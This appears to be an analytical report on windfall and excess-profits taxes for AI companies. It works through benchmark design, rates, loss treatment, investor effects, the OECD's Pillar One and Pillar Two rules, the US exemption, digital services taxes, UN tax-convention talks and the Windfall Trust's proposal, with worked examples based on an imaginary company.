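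American politicians have been vague about the details. Senator Mark Kelly wants the industry to pay into an "AI Horizon Fund", but his plan mentions taxes on profits or revenues without choosing a mechanism, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes. Ramzanali lists 34 ways to tax AI without recommending one over the others. A windfall profits tax is number 23, among the taxes on AI companies and their products, and a higher corporate income tax is listed separately as a general reform.

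Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe want to tax its profits because that would discourage investment. One 2023 proposal called for governments to cap AI profits by law above a high threshold. A more ambitious version might take 80% or more of all AI profits, in the hope that companies would stop racing one another. Some of the revenue would pay for safety research. Employing 400 researchers at $400,000 each would have cost $160m a year, about 0.04% of US corporate tax revenue.

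Profit is a poor measure of danger, though. A profitable maker of translation software would owe the full tax, but a company that built a dangerous system at a loss would owe nothing. The tax would slow that company only if its investors were counting on large profits later.

### Which companies count

Chip designers, cloud companies, model developers and thousands of smaller companies that build products on the models all earn money from AI. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that picking the right company to tax is hard because "AI-ness" is difficult to define. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, see the same difficulty in any tax aimed specifically at AI.

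If the tax defined AI companies as those whose main business is developing AI models, it would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are losing money, and leave out Nvidia, which is profitable. A definition that included every business using AI would soon cover almost every large company.

The IMF economists avoid the problem by applying the tax to all industries. An economist would see little reason to tax the rent from a chatbot but not the rent from a drug patent. The disadvantage is political, because a general tax would give drug companies, banks and oil producers a reason to oppose it, and voters who wanted AI companies to pay might not see the connection.

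A government could limit the tax to very large companies by exempting, say, the first $10bn of profit. It would then have to treat a parent company and its subsidiaries as one business. Otherwise a company could split into 20 subsidiaries and claim the exemption 20 times.

### Finding the AI profit inside a larger company

If the tax applies only to profit from AI, a company like Microsoft has to separate that profit from the rest. Suppose a technology company's AI division has sales of $80bn, spends $10bn on staff and other costs, and runs its models in the cloud division's data centres. If the cloud division charges $40bn for the computing, the AI division makes a profit of $30bn. If it charges $60bn, the AI division makes $10bn and the cloud division makes $20bn more. The company's total profit before tax is the same, but at a tax rate of 20% the higher internal price saves it up to $4bn.

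Tax authorities already deal with internal prices, usually by asking what an unrelated customer would have paid. That works well for oil, which has a published price. Computing power is harder to price. Anthropic recently paid far more for short-term capacity than for capacity under its multi-year contracts, so the company in the example could defend either price as a market price.

Dividing up revenue is no easier. Microsoft builds AI assistants into its office software, and Google puts AI-written answers on the same page as its search advertisements. Nobody can observe how many of these subscriptions and advertisements customers would have bought without the AI. Faivre and Cen raise a similar question about electricity, asking whether the power behind ordinary search results counts as AI use if those results indirectly produce training data.

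Taxing gains on shareholdings could also mean taxing the same profits twice. If Amazon's gain on its Anthropic shares counted as AI profit, the government could tax Amazon when the shares rose and Anthropic when it earned the money.

A tax on the whole company's excess profit makes most of this unnecessary. But depending on the benchmark, it may also tax rents that Microsoft was earning from Windows long before it sold any AI.

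### The benchmark

The table applies a 20% tax to the imaginary company, using two benchmarks. The first exempts a 10% return on capital. The second exempts profit up to 120% of the average for the previous four years. The EU's solidarity contribution also exempted profit up to 120% of a four-year average, but its base period was fixed.

| Benchmark | Excess profit, ordinary year | Tax at 20% | Excess profit, extreme year | Tax at 20% |
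|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% return on capital | $140bn | $28bn | $2tn | $400bn |
| 120% of past average profit | $80bn | $16bn | $2.16tn | $432bn |

The company's profit averaged $100bn before the ordinary year, so the threshold for that year is 120% of $100bn, or $120bn. The extreme year is assumed to follow four ordinary years, so its threshold is 120% of $200bn, or $240bn. All the figures are based on the assumptions that the company doesn't change its behaviour and that one government can tax all of its profit.

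A past-profit benchmark roughly isolates an established company's gain from AI, because its old profits from products like Windows or Google Search are already in the average. But if the average moves forward each year, a lasting monopoly would escape the tax. After four years in a row of profits averaging $2.4tn, the threshold would be 120% of that, or $2.88tn, and the company would owe nothing on another year of $2.4tn.

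A government could fix the base period permanently, but that would be harsh on young companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly made losses, so their average past profit is zero at best. All their later profit would count as excess, including the normal return on the large sums their investors have put in.

A benchmark based on capital treats old and new companies alike and doesn't expire, but the capital is hard to measure. Much of an AI developer's investment goes into research salaries and training runs. Accountants usually treat most of that spending as a running cost, so it doesn't appear among the company's assets. Suppose the imaginary company had spent another $300bn on research that was still generating income. Counting that spending would raise the company's capital from $600bn to $900bn and the normal return from $60bn to $90bn. The excess would fall to $110bn and the tax to $22bn.

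An error in choosing the normal return would also be serious at today's level of profit, but it would matter little if a company earned 2% of gross world product. At 8%, which some governments used in wartime, the excess is $152bn in the ordinary year and $2.08tn in the extreme year. At 15%, it is $110bn and $1.8tn.

### The rate

In theory the rate could be very high. *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI* says that governments could tax rents "at rates approaching 100 percent" without distorting investment. The passage is about a distant future in which AI systems make most investment decisions, but the same logic applies to any rent.

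A government can't observe the normal return, so it may set the benchmark too low. Suppose investors in a risky business need 15%, but the law sets the normal return at 10%. With a 20% tax on the excess, a project has to earn 16.25% before tax to leave them with 15%. With a 90% tax, it has to earn 60%. An error in the benchmark therefore does little harm at a low tax rate, but at 90% it would stop almost every project.

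High rates also make companies careless with money. If the government takes 80% of excess profit, a $1m party costs the shareholders only $200,000. A cap on profits is a tax of 100% above the threshold, so it removes any reason to earn more. If the law let the imaginary company keep $200bn a year, the cap would appear to bring in $2.2tn in the extreme year. But the company would gain nothing by earning that money, and might spend it on its staff or cut its prices instead. Lower prices would share the gain with customers but leave the government with little revenue.

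An excess profits tax of 20% might raise less than better enforcement of the ordinary corporate tax. The official US rate of 21% would take $42bn of the company's $200bn profit. At a little over 4%, the rate the four big technology companies paid on their American profits in 2025, it would owe about $8.5bn. Collecting the difference would raise roughly $33bn, compared with $28bn from the excess profits tax, though some of the $33bn is tax that companies have only postponed.

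### Past losses, research and write-offs

An excess profits tax that used the existing definition of taxable profit might raise nothing. A company that pays 4% when the official rate is 21% in effect pays tax on about a fifth of its profit. If deductions explained the whole difference, the imaginary company would have a taxable profit of about $40bn in the ordinary year. That is less than the $60bn normal return, so it would have no excess to tax.

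The immediate write-off for equipment explains much of the difference. Wamhoff and colleagues note that the 2025 tax law made this deduction permanent, and suggest that Congress could return to gradual deductions. Three authors at the Tax Foundation oppose limiting write-offs for data centres in particular. According to Thomson Reuters, they would rather tax "resulting profits", which they think captures the gains from AI without making the United States less competitive. A well-designed excess profits tax would fit that principle, though they aren't endorsing one here.

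An excess profits tax on AI companies would have to avoid giving the same relief twice. Letting a company write off its investment immediately leaves the normal return untaxed, and so does spreading the deduction over a project's life and exempting a 10% return. Suppose a company could combine the immediate write-off with the 10% exemption on a $100m project that pays back $110m a year later. At a tax rate of 20%, it would save $20m now and pay $20m a year later, so the government would in effect be giving it an interest-free loan.

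Losses also need careful treatment. Suppose a developer loses $20bn a year for three years and makes its first profit in the fourth. If it can deduct only the losses themselves, $60bn of its profit is exempt from the tax. But its investors had to wait for that deduction, and at 10% annual interest it should be worth about $73bn by the fourth year. The longer a company takes to become profitable, the more a deduction without interest understates what its investors put in.

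The law also has to define what counts as a loss. Most of Anthropic's recent net loss was a $94bn accounting charge, not money spent on building AI. If the charge counted as a loss for this tax, it could save Anthropic almost $19bn at a 20% rate.

### One-off or permanent

A one-off tax is simplest when companies have already recorded the profits, as Britain's privatised utilities had when the government taxed them in 1997. A one-off tax on AI today would raise nothing from OpenAI and would have to raise most of its money from Nvidia and the big technology companies. A government that waited until the developers earned extreme profits would collect far more, but if it taxed only a single year, it would miss most of any rents that lasted for decades.

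Many politicians are inclined to wait. An analyst at the Bipartisan Policy Center, quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*, said that strong profits at AI companies "could be another signal for policymakers to get involved". But by the time profits are strong, many early investors may have sold their shares, and the companies would have far more money to spend opposing the tax.

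Legislators could pass a permanent tax before the profits exist. Developers would pay nothing while they were losing money, and anyone buying shares would know the terms. But legislators would be choosing a benchmark for an industry that may look completely different by the time the tax applies.

### Would investors still take the risk?

A 40% tax on only successful ventures was enough to stop the venture described earlier, which had a one-in-five chance of success. A much lower rate can have the same effect on a group of AI start-ups that mostly fail.

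Suppose a fund puts $1bn into each of ten start-ups. Nine fail completely, and a year later the tenth pays back $12bn. A normal return of 10% would have turned the fund's $10bn into $11bn, so its true excess is $1bn. But the tax authority assesses only the successful company, which turned $1bn into $12bn. It exempts a 10% return and taxes the remaining $10.9bn of profit at 20%, which comes to $2.18bn. The fund is left with $9.82bn, less than the $10bn it invested. Any rate above about 9% would leave it with less than a normal return.

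That result depends on how profitable the start-ups are as a group. If the tenth company had paid back $20bn, the fund would have kept $16.2bn after tax and would invest again. Nobody knows which case better describes AI.

Founders and early employees would bear some of the tax through lower share prices, because investors who expect the tax will pay less for the same stake. A project can still go ahead if it is worth more than it costs after the tax, but the tax would stop projects that were only just worth funding.

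Big companies have an advantage over start-ups in deducting losses. If Microsoft loses $10bn on an AI project, it can deduct the loss from its other profits straight away, so the government bears part of it. A start-up has no other profits from which to deduct a loss. A tax that covered only AI profit could remove Microsoft's advantage, since the company might no longer be able to deduct the cost of a failed AI project from its earnings on office software. That is another argument for taxing whole companies, although such a tax would favour companies that are already dominant.

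An older objection applies to taxes on capital in general. In the 1980s the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd showed that, under certain assumptions, the best long-run tax rate on income from capital is zero, partly because the damage compounds. If $100 grows at 10% a year for 30 years, it becomes about $1,745. A 20% tax on each year's return reduces the growth rate to 8% and the final sum to about $1,006, which is 42% less. Brollo and colleagues note that later work has challenged the assumptions, and that some tax on capital income is probably efficient under more realistic ones. The damage in this example also comes from taxing the normal return, which a well-designed excess profits tax exempts.

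A critic of the Windfall Clause illustrates the objection with a moderately risky project that would earn an attractive 20% return before tax. Corporate tax takes about 25% of the profit and the Clause takes another 50%, leaving investors with a 5% return. They could probably do better elsewhere, so the project never happens.

The arithmetic is right if the donation isn't tax-deductible, but 50% is the Clause's top rate and applies only to profit above an extremely high threshold, which very few companies would ever exceed. The example would be realistic for a company that did, because the Clause would take half of any additional profit, however much capital the new project needed.

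An excess profits tax can have the same effect or a much milder one, depending on the benchmark. If the law exempts a 10% return on capital, each new project increases the exemption, and only the project's return above 10% is taxable. If the law exempts a fixed amount based on past profit, the whole return on a new project is taxable once the company's profit exceeds that amount. The table shows what is left of the 20% return in each case, after the critic's 25% corporate tax.

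| Extra tax | Return left for investors |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 20% of the return above 10% | 13% |
| 20% of the whole return | 11% |
| 50% of the return above 10% | 10% |
| 50% of the whole return | 5% |

The critic's result appears only in the last row. At the illustrative 20% rate, investors keep a return of more than 10% with either benchmark. They might still refuse to invest if the project were risky enough to need a return of, say, 14%.

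### Loss relief, high thresholds and early notice

The most direct remedy is again for the government to share losses at the same rate as gains. In the example of the ten start-ups, the government would pay 20% of each failure's $1.1bn shortfall, or $1.98bn in total. It would keep $0.2bn of the $2.18bn it collected, which is 20% of the fund's true excess.

Paying companies cash for their losses would be very hard to defend politically. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9bn in 2025, so at a rate of 20% the government would have owed it about $4.2bn, and more once the normal return it didn't earn was included. Cash payments would also tempt people to set up companies that were never meant to succeed. Letting companies carry losses forward with interest would be safer, but only companies that survived would benefit, as under the existing rules.

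A high threshold works better if it is set in dollars than as a rate of return. If the government taxed only profit above a 30% return on capital, the imaginary company would owe $4bn instead of $28bn in the ordinary year, and $240bn instead of $400bn in the extreme year. But that threshold would hardly help the fund, because its one successful company earned a return of 1,100%. Exempting the first $50bn of excess profit would free that company from the tax, while the imaginary company would owe $18bn in the ordinary year and $390bn in the extreme year.

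Even a tax that applied only to extreme profits would make investing today somewhat less attractive. A 1% chance of an extra $2tn is worth $20bn on average, and a 20% tax would reduce that to $16bn. This would not change the decisions of investors who would fund the company for its ordinary profits alone, but it could matter to those counting on the chance of extreme ones.

Announcing the tax early spares investors from guessing what a future government might do, but only if they believe the terms will last. Britain's oil and gas levy gives them reason to doubt this, because governments have raised and extended it more than once since it was introduced in 2022.

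Early notice also gives companies time to shift their profits to another country. Brollo and colleagues consider this a serious risk for AI, whose most valuable assets are intangible, and recommend that countries adopt a common approach. According to the Environmental Change Institute's summary of his paper, the Oxford researcher Francesco Fuso Nerini lists windfall taxes on extraordinary AI profits among governments' options but warns that national borders often limit what they can achieve.

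## The OECD's rules for very profitable multinationals, and a plan to extend them

A government can tax only the profit that its laws reach, and a multinational has considerable choice over where it reports its profit. Partly for that reason, the IMF economists who suggested taxing excess profits recommended that countries take a common approach. The closest existing approach is a pair of plans that governments negotiated through the OECD. Pillar One would give the countries where customers are located the right to tax part of the largest companies' profits. Pillar Two sets a minimum tax rate of 15%. Neither plan is a windfall tax. The United States has stalled Pillar One and won an exemption from much of Pillar Two.

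### How profit leaves a country

Tax law generally treats each subsidiary of a multinational as a separate business and taxes it where it declares its profit. The Tax Justice Network calls this the "pay-where-you-say" approach in *OECD collapse will lock in countries' tax losses to US firms*.

Suppose an AI company sells $10bn of subscriptions in France. Its French subsidiary spends $400m on staff and marketing, and pays $9.5bn to a sister company for the right to sell the model. The sister company is in a country with no corporate tax. France can tax the remaining $100m, which yields $25m at a rate of 25%. If the group makes 40 cents of profit on every dollar of sales, its French sales generated $4bn of profit, and tax on that would be $1bn. A 20% windfall tax would add at most $20m, because it would apply to the same $100m.

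The French authorities could argue that an unrelated company would have paid less than $9.5bn, but there are few sales to compare the price with because AI developers rarely sell full rights to their best models.

Estimates of the worldwide loss vary widely. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* gives a range of $100bn to $240bn a year. The Trust, a non-profit that works on the economic effects of AI, also says that companies shift around 40% of global corporate profits offshore, but the study it cites measured only the profits that multinationals make outside their home countries. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, puts the annual loss at $348bn and attributes just under a third of it to American multinationals. It estimates that those companies cost Germany $16bn a year, France $14bn and Britain $9bn.

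Many countries can't tax a foreign AI company's profit, even if the company shifts none of it abroad. Under a rule from the 1920s that is common in tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's profit only if the company has a physical presence there. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Facebook, which has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there. An AI company has even less need for a local office, since it can serve users from a data centre on another continent.

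Google pays more than 80% of its corporate tax in the United States but makes less than half of its sales there, according to the Windfall Trust. Some of that imbalance is defensible, because much of Google's research and management happens in the United States. But a country that uses AI but doesn't develop it would collect little tax from a windfall, however much its people spent on AI services.

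Such a country can still tax the spending through a value-added tax. About 170 countries have one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). But sellers normally pass the tax on to their customers, and it raises money whether or not the seller earns any rent.

### Pillar One and the 25% share

Pillar One would start with a multinational group's total profit, wherever the group books it, and allocate part of it, called Amount A, to countries in proportion to the group's sales there. The OECD explains the scheme in *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* (2023).

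The rules cover companies with revenue above €20bn a year and a pre-tax profit above 10% of revenue. They exclude oil and mining, regulated financial services, defence, and some businesses that operate almost entirely within one country. If a group's overall margin is too low, the rules test each division that its accounts report separately, so a retailer with thin margins could owe tax on a very profitable cloud business. Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet would easily pass both tests on their latest results. OpenAI and Anthropic have enough revenue but would fail the profit test because neither makes a profit.

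A company that suddenly became profitable would not be covered at first. According to the OECD's factsheets, a company new to the rules must also have had a margin above 10% in at least two of the previous four years, and on average over five years. If an AI developer made losses through 2028 and then a 40% margin every year, its profits in 2029 and 2030 would not be covered, and its old losses could keep the five-year average too low for longer. This delay is sensible if the aim is to ignore a single lucky year, but it is a weakness if the rule is used to tax windfalls.

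The next step is to measure the group's profit. The calculation starts from the published accounts, deducts losses from earlier years, and removes items such as dividends and gains on shareholdings. Amazon's gain on its Anthropic shares should therefore mostly stay out. Residual profit is whatever exceeds 10% of revenue, and Pillar One reallocates a quarter of it:

*Amount A = 25% × (profit – 10% of revenue)*

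In the ordinary year, the imaginary company makes a profit of $200bn on revenue of $500bn. Subtracting 10% of revenue, or $50bn, leaves a residual profit of $150bn, so Amount A is $37.5bn. In the extreme year, 10% of revenue is $600bn, the residual profit is $1.8tn and Amount A is $450bn.

These are amounts of profit, not tax. A country with 5% of the company's sales could tax $1.875bn of profit in the ordinary year, and at a 25% rate it would collect $469m. In the extreme year it could tax $22.5bn and would collect $5.6bn at the same rate.

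To divide up the profit, the company has to work out where people use its services. For online advertising, that means where the viewers are. Cloud computing has a separate rule. A company without reliable information can use statistics instead, such as each country's share of consumption. AI developers may often need to do this. For example, when a developer sells access to its model to the maker of a translation app, only the app maker may know where the users are.

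A country qualifies if the company makes at least €1m in sales there, or €250,000 if the country's economy is smaller than €40bn. The company doesn't need an office there.

Countries that already tax a lot of the company's profit get less. Suppose a country is due $1.875bn under the formula but already taxes $1bn of excess profit at a local subsidiary. In most cases, its allocation would fall by 35% of that $1bn, to $1.525bn. If the subsidiary mainly does marketing and distribution, the reduction would be 90%, leaving $975m. For poorer countries, the usual 35% reduction is lowered to 25%.

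Whenever one country gains the right to tax some profit, another has to give relief on the same amount. This obligation falls first on countries where the company's profit is highest compared with its payroll and depreciation, typically those where it holds patents and other intangible assets. Suppose the countries where the customers are tax the $37.5bn at an average of 20%, raising $7.5bn. If the profit was previously in a country with no corporate tax, all of that is new revenue. If the United States was taxing it at 21%, the American government loses as much as $7.9bn, which would leave governments as a whole slightly worse off.

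The worldwide gain was therefore never going to be large. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *OECD releases new text on Pillar One implementation* reports an OECD forecast of up to 32 billion a year, with low- and middle-income countries gaining most. (The article gives the figure in euros, but the OECD's estimate was in dollars.)

Residual profit is also a rough measure of economic rent. For the imaginary company, it is close to the profit above a 10% return on capital, which was $140bn in the ordinary year and $2tn in the extreme one. But if a company needed $300bn of data centres to earn $20bn on revenue of $100bn, its return on capital would be under 7%, which is less than investors need. Even so, $10bn of its profit would count as residual under Pillar One. The gap between the two measures matters more for AI companies than for older software businesses, which needed far less equipment.

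### Pillar Two and the 15% floor

Pillar Two applies to multinationals with revenue of at least €750m a year, so it covers thousands of companies that Pillar One would exclude. It works country by country. If a company pays 25% on its profit in one country and 5% on an equal profit in another, its average rate is 15%, but it still owes a top-up of 10% on the profit in the second country.

The country where the company booked the profit has the first claim on the top-up, if it has passed a domestic minimum tax. If it hasn't, the parent company's home country can collect the top-up, and if that country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. A tax haven gains nothing by refusing to join, because another government will collect the tax.

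The imaginary company would have to pay at least 15% of its total profit in tax, or $30bn in the ordinary year and $360bn in the extreme year. These are upper limits on the extra tax, for two reasons. The minimum applies to a company's total tax, so a company that already pays 21% everywhere owes nothing extra. Pillar Two also exempts a modest return on payroll and physical assets. If the exemption were 5% of assets and the company had $400bn of data centres, $20bn of profit would be exempt and the minimum in the ordinary year would fall to $27bn.

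In 2025 the four large technology companies described earlier paid tax of just over 4% on their American profits. If the imaginary company paid that rate on all its profits, raising it to 15% would yield almost $22bn. The actual yield would be smaller, because Pillar Two gives credit for much of the tax that a company has only postponed by writing off equipment early.

Before the United States won its exemption, the OECD expected the minimum tax to raise up to $200bn a year, according to its announcement *Inclusive Framework releases new multilateral convention to address tax challenges*. Large companies in every industry would owe the same 15%, whether or not they work on AI and whether they earn monopoly profits or less than a normal return.

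### The exemption for American companies

Pillar Two would have let other governments tax an American company's profits if the United States taxed them too lightly. The United States objected, and in June 2025 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the parts of Pillar Two that allow this. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the official reason is that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits adequately.

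On 5 January 2026, the OECD announced that 147 countries and jurisdictions had accepted this "side by side" arrangement. In principle, any country with strong enough tax rules can qualify, but so far only the United States has, according to EY (2026). The exemption applies from the start of 2026, so American groups remain subject to the full rules for 2024 and 2025.

They also still owe other countries' domestic minimum taxes. Suppose the imaginary company is American and books $60bn of profit in a country where it would otherwise pay no tax. If that country has a domestic minimum tax, it can still collect up to $9bn. If it doesn't, other countries can no longer tax the profit, and only the American government can. Other countries also can't top up the tax on profit the company books in the United States.

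In return, other governments got a renewed commitment to domestic minimum taxes and a review of the arrangement by 2029, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*. The OECD says in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* that the review should keep the playing field level. The package also treats tax incentives tied to real business activity more generously, and these could include some incentives for data centres.

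The Tax Justice Network called the deal a surrender and complained that neither the OECD nor its members had published an estimate of the cost. It also says that American multinationals now shift twice as much profit from other countries into the United States as they did in 2016. If so, the exemption protects profit in the country where it has been accumulating. The leading AI developers and most of their biggest suppliers are American, so the exemption removes much of Pillar Two's ability to tax an AI windfall.

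### Pillar One's stalemate and digital services taxes

The OECD published the text of the Pillar One convention in October 2023, but didn't open it for signature. Brazil, Colombia and India objected to parts of it, according to Taylor Wessing's *OECD publishes Pillar One convention*. The convention can take effect only if at least 30 countries ratify it, including the home countries of at least 60% of the companies it would initially cover. So many of those companies are American that the United States in practice has a veto. In January 2025 the Trump administration withdrew American support for the OECD deal.

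Governments are now discussing what might replace Pillar One. Motala, in *G7 France*, writes that it has "effectively been shelved" and urges the G7 to create a successor. An OECD report from April described a wish to resume talks on taxing the digital economy, though EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report' ahead of G20 Finance Ministers* (2026) notes that it gave no timeline. In May the G7 finance ministers (2026) asked for a progress report by the end of the year. After three years, the participating countries are back at the stage of agreeing on what the problem is. At the end of October, they told the OECD to draw up a plan for continuing the work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

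Some countries have taxed foreign technology companies on their own in the meantime. A digital services tax takes a small percentage of revenue from local users, so it can apply to companies with no local office, and the government doesn't have to work out their profit. Kenya introduced a 1.5% tax of this kind in 2021, which raised only $5m in 2024. It then switched to a levy that works out at 3% of foreign providers' digital revenue. Human Rights Watch reports that the two taxes together raised $12m in a later fiscal year. Kenya has no tax treaty with the United States that would stop it from taxing American companies, but it has trouble collecting from companies that operate from abroad.

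Countries that joined Pillar One would have to abolish these taxes and promise not to introduce new ones. A country with many AI users could lose revenue by joining. If it accounts for 5% of the imaginary company's sales, a 3% tax on those sales would raise $750m in the ordinary year, compared with $469m from Amount A. In the extreme year, the tax would raise $9bn, compared with $5.6bn. At a corporate tax rate of 25%, Amount A raises more than the 3% tax only if the company's profit margin is above 58%.

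A digital services tax, like any tax on revenue, falls even on companies that are losing money, and sellers may pass it on to local customers. It can also provoke retaliation. Human Rights Watch says American pressure has already led other countries to withdraw such taxes, and that Kenya faces the same pressure.

### The talks at the United Nations

Many developing countries have concluded that they will get a better deal at the United Nations, where negotiators are working on a framework convention and two protocols. One protocol is on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones, and the other is on resolving disputes. Negotiators had published formal drafts of all three texts by September 2026, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). The sixth session began in Nairobi on 30 November and runs until 10 December, three more will follow in 2027, and the texts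 are due before the General Assembly that September (Bajpai, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, 2026).

The draft published in 2025 goes further than Pillar One. Article 4 would recognise that every country where a company carries out business activities has a right to tax the income from them, including countries where "markets are located and revenues are generated". African countries have proposed letting governments tax a company where its customers pay and where it engages with the market, which would cover digital subscriptions.

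The Tax Justice Network wants countries to divide a multinational's entire profit by a formula based on where it employs people and sells things. If the formula gave equal weight to staff and sales, a country with 5% of the imaginary company's sales and none of its staff would get 2.5% of the $200bn profit, or $5bn. That is more than two and a half times its share under Pillar One. The draft article doesn't prescribe such a formula, though, and countries with a right to tax income would still have to agree on how much of it each may tax.

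They are not close to agreement on that. Ireland spoke in Nairobi for all 27 EU members. It asked for optional protocols and a convention that complements existing rules and lets states honour their existing commitments, according to the Tax Justice Network's live updates page, *UN tax convention*. The African Group has pushed for firmer duties. For example, the draft article on harmful tax practices would only have countries "explore" measures, and the group wants that changed to "adopt".

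Some states also support requiring members to renegotiate older tax treaties to fit the new convention, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. That could remove the physical-presence rule from treaties between members. The United States has walked out of the negotiations and would have no such duty, so its existing treaties would still protect American companies in the countries that signed them.

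### What the OECD has said about taxing AI

The OECD has not proposed a windfall tax on AI companies. In *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), its experts on the future of AI included concentration of power and worsening inequality among ten priority risks. The policy priorities in the paper's summary include clearer liability rules, "red lines" for AI and more money for safety research, but no tax.

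The latest edition of the OECD tax department's annual survey, *Tax Policy Reforms 2026* (Fichmann, Estgen and colleagues, 2026), covers 92 jurisdictions. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *OECD finds tax reforms favor investment while budget pressures grow* that governments introduced fairly few measures to raise revenue in 2025 and offered incentives for investment, even though their budgets were under pressure. Some combined targeted tax breaks with higher charges on particular industries or products, which is far from a coordinated tax on extreme profits.

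The progress report the G7 requested is about the digital economy, which includes AI companies as well as search engines and online shops. Governments that want to tax AI have given the OECD little to coordinate. In 2024, Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called for taxing AI across Europe but admitted he was unsure how, according to Bloomberg Government.

### A higher floor and a larger share

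The Windfall Trust wants to use the two pillars as the top tier of a progressive corporate tax. Most countries tax company profits at about the same rate, whatever the company's size. Under the Trust's plan, international rules would set a higher rate for the largest and most profitable multinationals, and each country would decide how to tax other companies. A company like OpenAI might pay more than 30% on a profit of $100bn, while a small shop might pay 20%.

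The plan would change one number in each pillar. Countries would gradually raise the share of residual profit reallocated under Pillar One from 25% to 30%, 40% or even 50%. They would also raise Pillar Two's minimum rate from 15% to perhaps 25%. The table applies the highest of these figures to the imaginary company.

| | Ordinary year | Extreme year |
|---|---|---|
| Residual profit | $150bn | $1.8tn |
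| Profit reallocated at 25% | $37.5bn | $450bn |
| Profit reallocated at 50% | $75bn | $900bn |
| Minimum tax at 15% | up to $30bn | up to $360bn |
| Minimum tax at 25% | up to $50bn | up to $600bn |

The rows for reallocated profit show where governments may tax, and the last two rows show the minimum the company must pay in total, so the two should not be added together. A country with 5% of the sales would collect $938m instead of $469m in the ordinary year, again at a 25% tax rate. The higher minimum rate would raise an extra $20bn in the ordinary year and $240bn in the extreme year from a company that had been paying exactly 15%. It would raise an extra $8bn and $96bn from one that had been paying 21%. The 20% excess profits tax with a 10% exemption would raise $28bn in the ordinary year and $400bn in the extreme year, on top of whatever the company already paid.

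The Trust says that reallocating a larger share of profit would not change the total amount of tax. That is true only if the countries that gain profit charge the same tax rate as the countries that lose it. Moving another $37.5bn of profit from a country with no corporate tax to countries that charge 20% would raise $7.5bn.

Most of the new money would come from the higher minimum rate. The Trust's "ballpark estimate" is at least $400bn in additional revenue a year. The Trust starts from an OECD estimate that the 15% minimum would raise $155bn to $190bn, and reasons that a 25% minimum would raise far more because effective rates in most countries are between 15% and 25%. It also cites the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, which calculated that raising the rate to 21% could increase the European Union's minimum tax revenue from about €80bn to nearly €170bn.

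A rough check suggests that $400bn is the right order of magnitude. If revenue rose in a straight line from the European figures, a 25% rate would raise almost 2.9 times as much as a 15% rate. Applying that ratio to the OECD's range gives a total of $445bn to $545bn, about $290bn to $355bn more than at 15%. This estimate could be too low, since more countries would fall below the minimum rate as it rose, or too high, because companies and governments would react to the higher rate.

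But that estimate is for a broader tax than the one the Trust describes, because it covers every multinational with revenue above €750m, including many that earn no more than a normal return. The tax would raise less if only the largest and most profitable companies paid 25%. Applying that rate to all of them would deter some ordinary investment, because it would take part of the normal return as well as the rent. The exemption for payroll and equipment and the credit for early write-offs would reduce this effect.

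The Trust compares its $400bn with the roughly $500bn a year that developing countries need to deal with climate change. Very little of the money would automatically reach them, because the country where a company books its profit has first claim on the top-up, followed by the country where the company has its headquarters. Pillar Two has no mechanism for sending the money elsewhere, as a donor could.

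### Splitting up to avoid the tax

The Trust acknowledges that companies would have a strong incentive to split themselves into smaller ones. If the rate were 20% on the first $100bn of profit and 30% on the rest, a company with a profit of $200bn would owe $50bn. Two companies with $100bn each would owe $40bn in total, so the split would save $10bn a year.

Creating more subsidiaries wouldn't get the imaginary company below either revenue threshold, because both pillars count the whole group's revenue. The owners would have to break the business into companies with no common parent, for example by giving existing shareholders separate shares in each. Dividing its $500bn of revenue among 30 such companies could bring each below Pillar One's €20bn threshold. Getting below the €750m threshold for the minimum tax would take more than 500 companies.

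Splitting into even 30 companies would be difficult for an AI developer, because training a leading model is very expensive and the companies would have to share one model or pay for 30. If they shared one, the company that owned it could charge the others for it and would probably end up with most of the profit and plenty of revenue. The risk of splitting is greater if the plan adds steep new brackets at very high profits, because a split into two or three companies might then be worthwhile. This risk is a reason to raise the existing rates and leave the revenue thresholds low.

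### American refusal and the authors' doubts

American opposition is a much bigger problem. Without the United States, there would be no convention for the 50% share to apply to, and the 25% floor would not cover most of the profit of American companies. Suppose the imaginary company is American and books $120bn of its $200bn profit at home, $50bn in countries with a 25% domestic minimum tax, and $30bn in a country without one. The plan would then secure at most $12.5bn for the countries that joined it, instead of the $50bn in the table.

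Even that sum might not last, because a 25% floor elsewhere would give American technology companies a reason to book more profit in the United States, where the official rate is 21% and many of them pay far less. A German or Japanese competitor couldn't avoid the floor this way, because its home country could collect the top-up on its profits abroad. The plan is meant to restrain the most profitable AI companies, but it could give the American ones an advantage over their foreign rivals.

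The Trust expects every tax expert who has worked on the OECD negotiations to be deeply sceptical of the plan, "and rightfully so". It concedes that countries treat taxing rights as zero-sum and that both existing rates are already political compromises. It calls the plan a long-term strategy and "not a gameplan for 2026".

The Trust hopes that politics will change. Support in Washington was stronger under President Biden, and crises have made governments accept ideas they had considered impossible. The Trust cites the international monetary system that countries agreed on at the end of the Second World War and the direct payments many made to their citizens during the pandemic. A severe recession that people blamed on AI might make governments accept a global tax on profits too.

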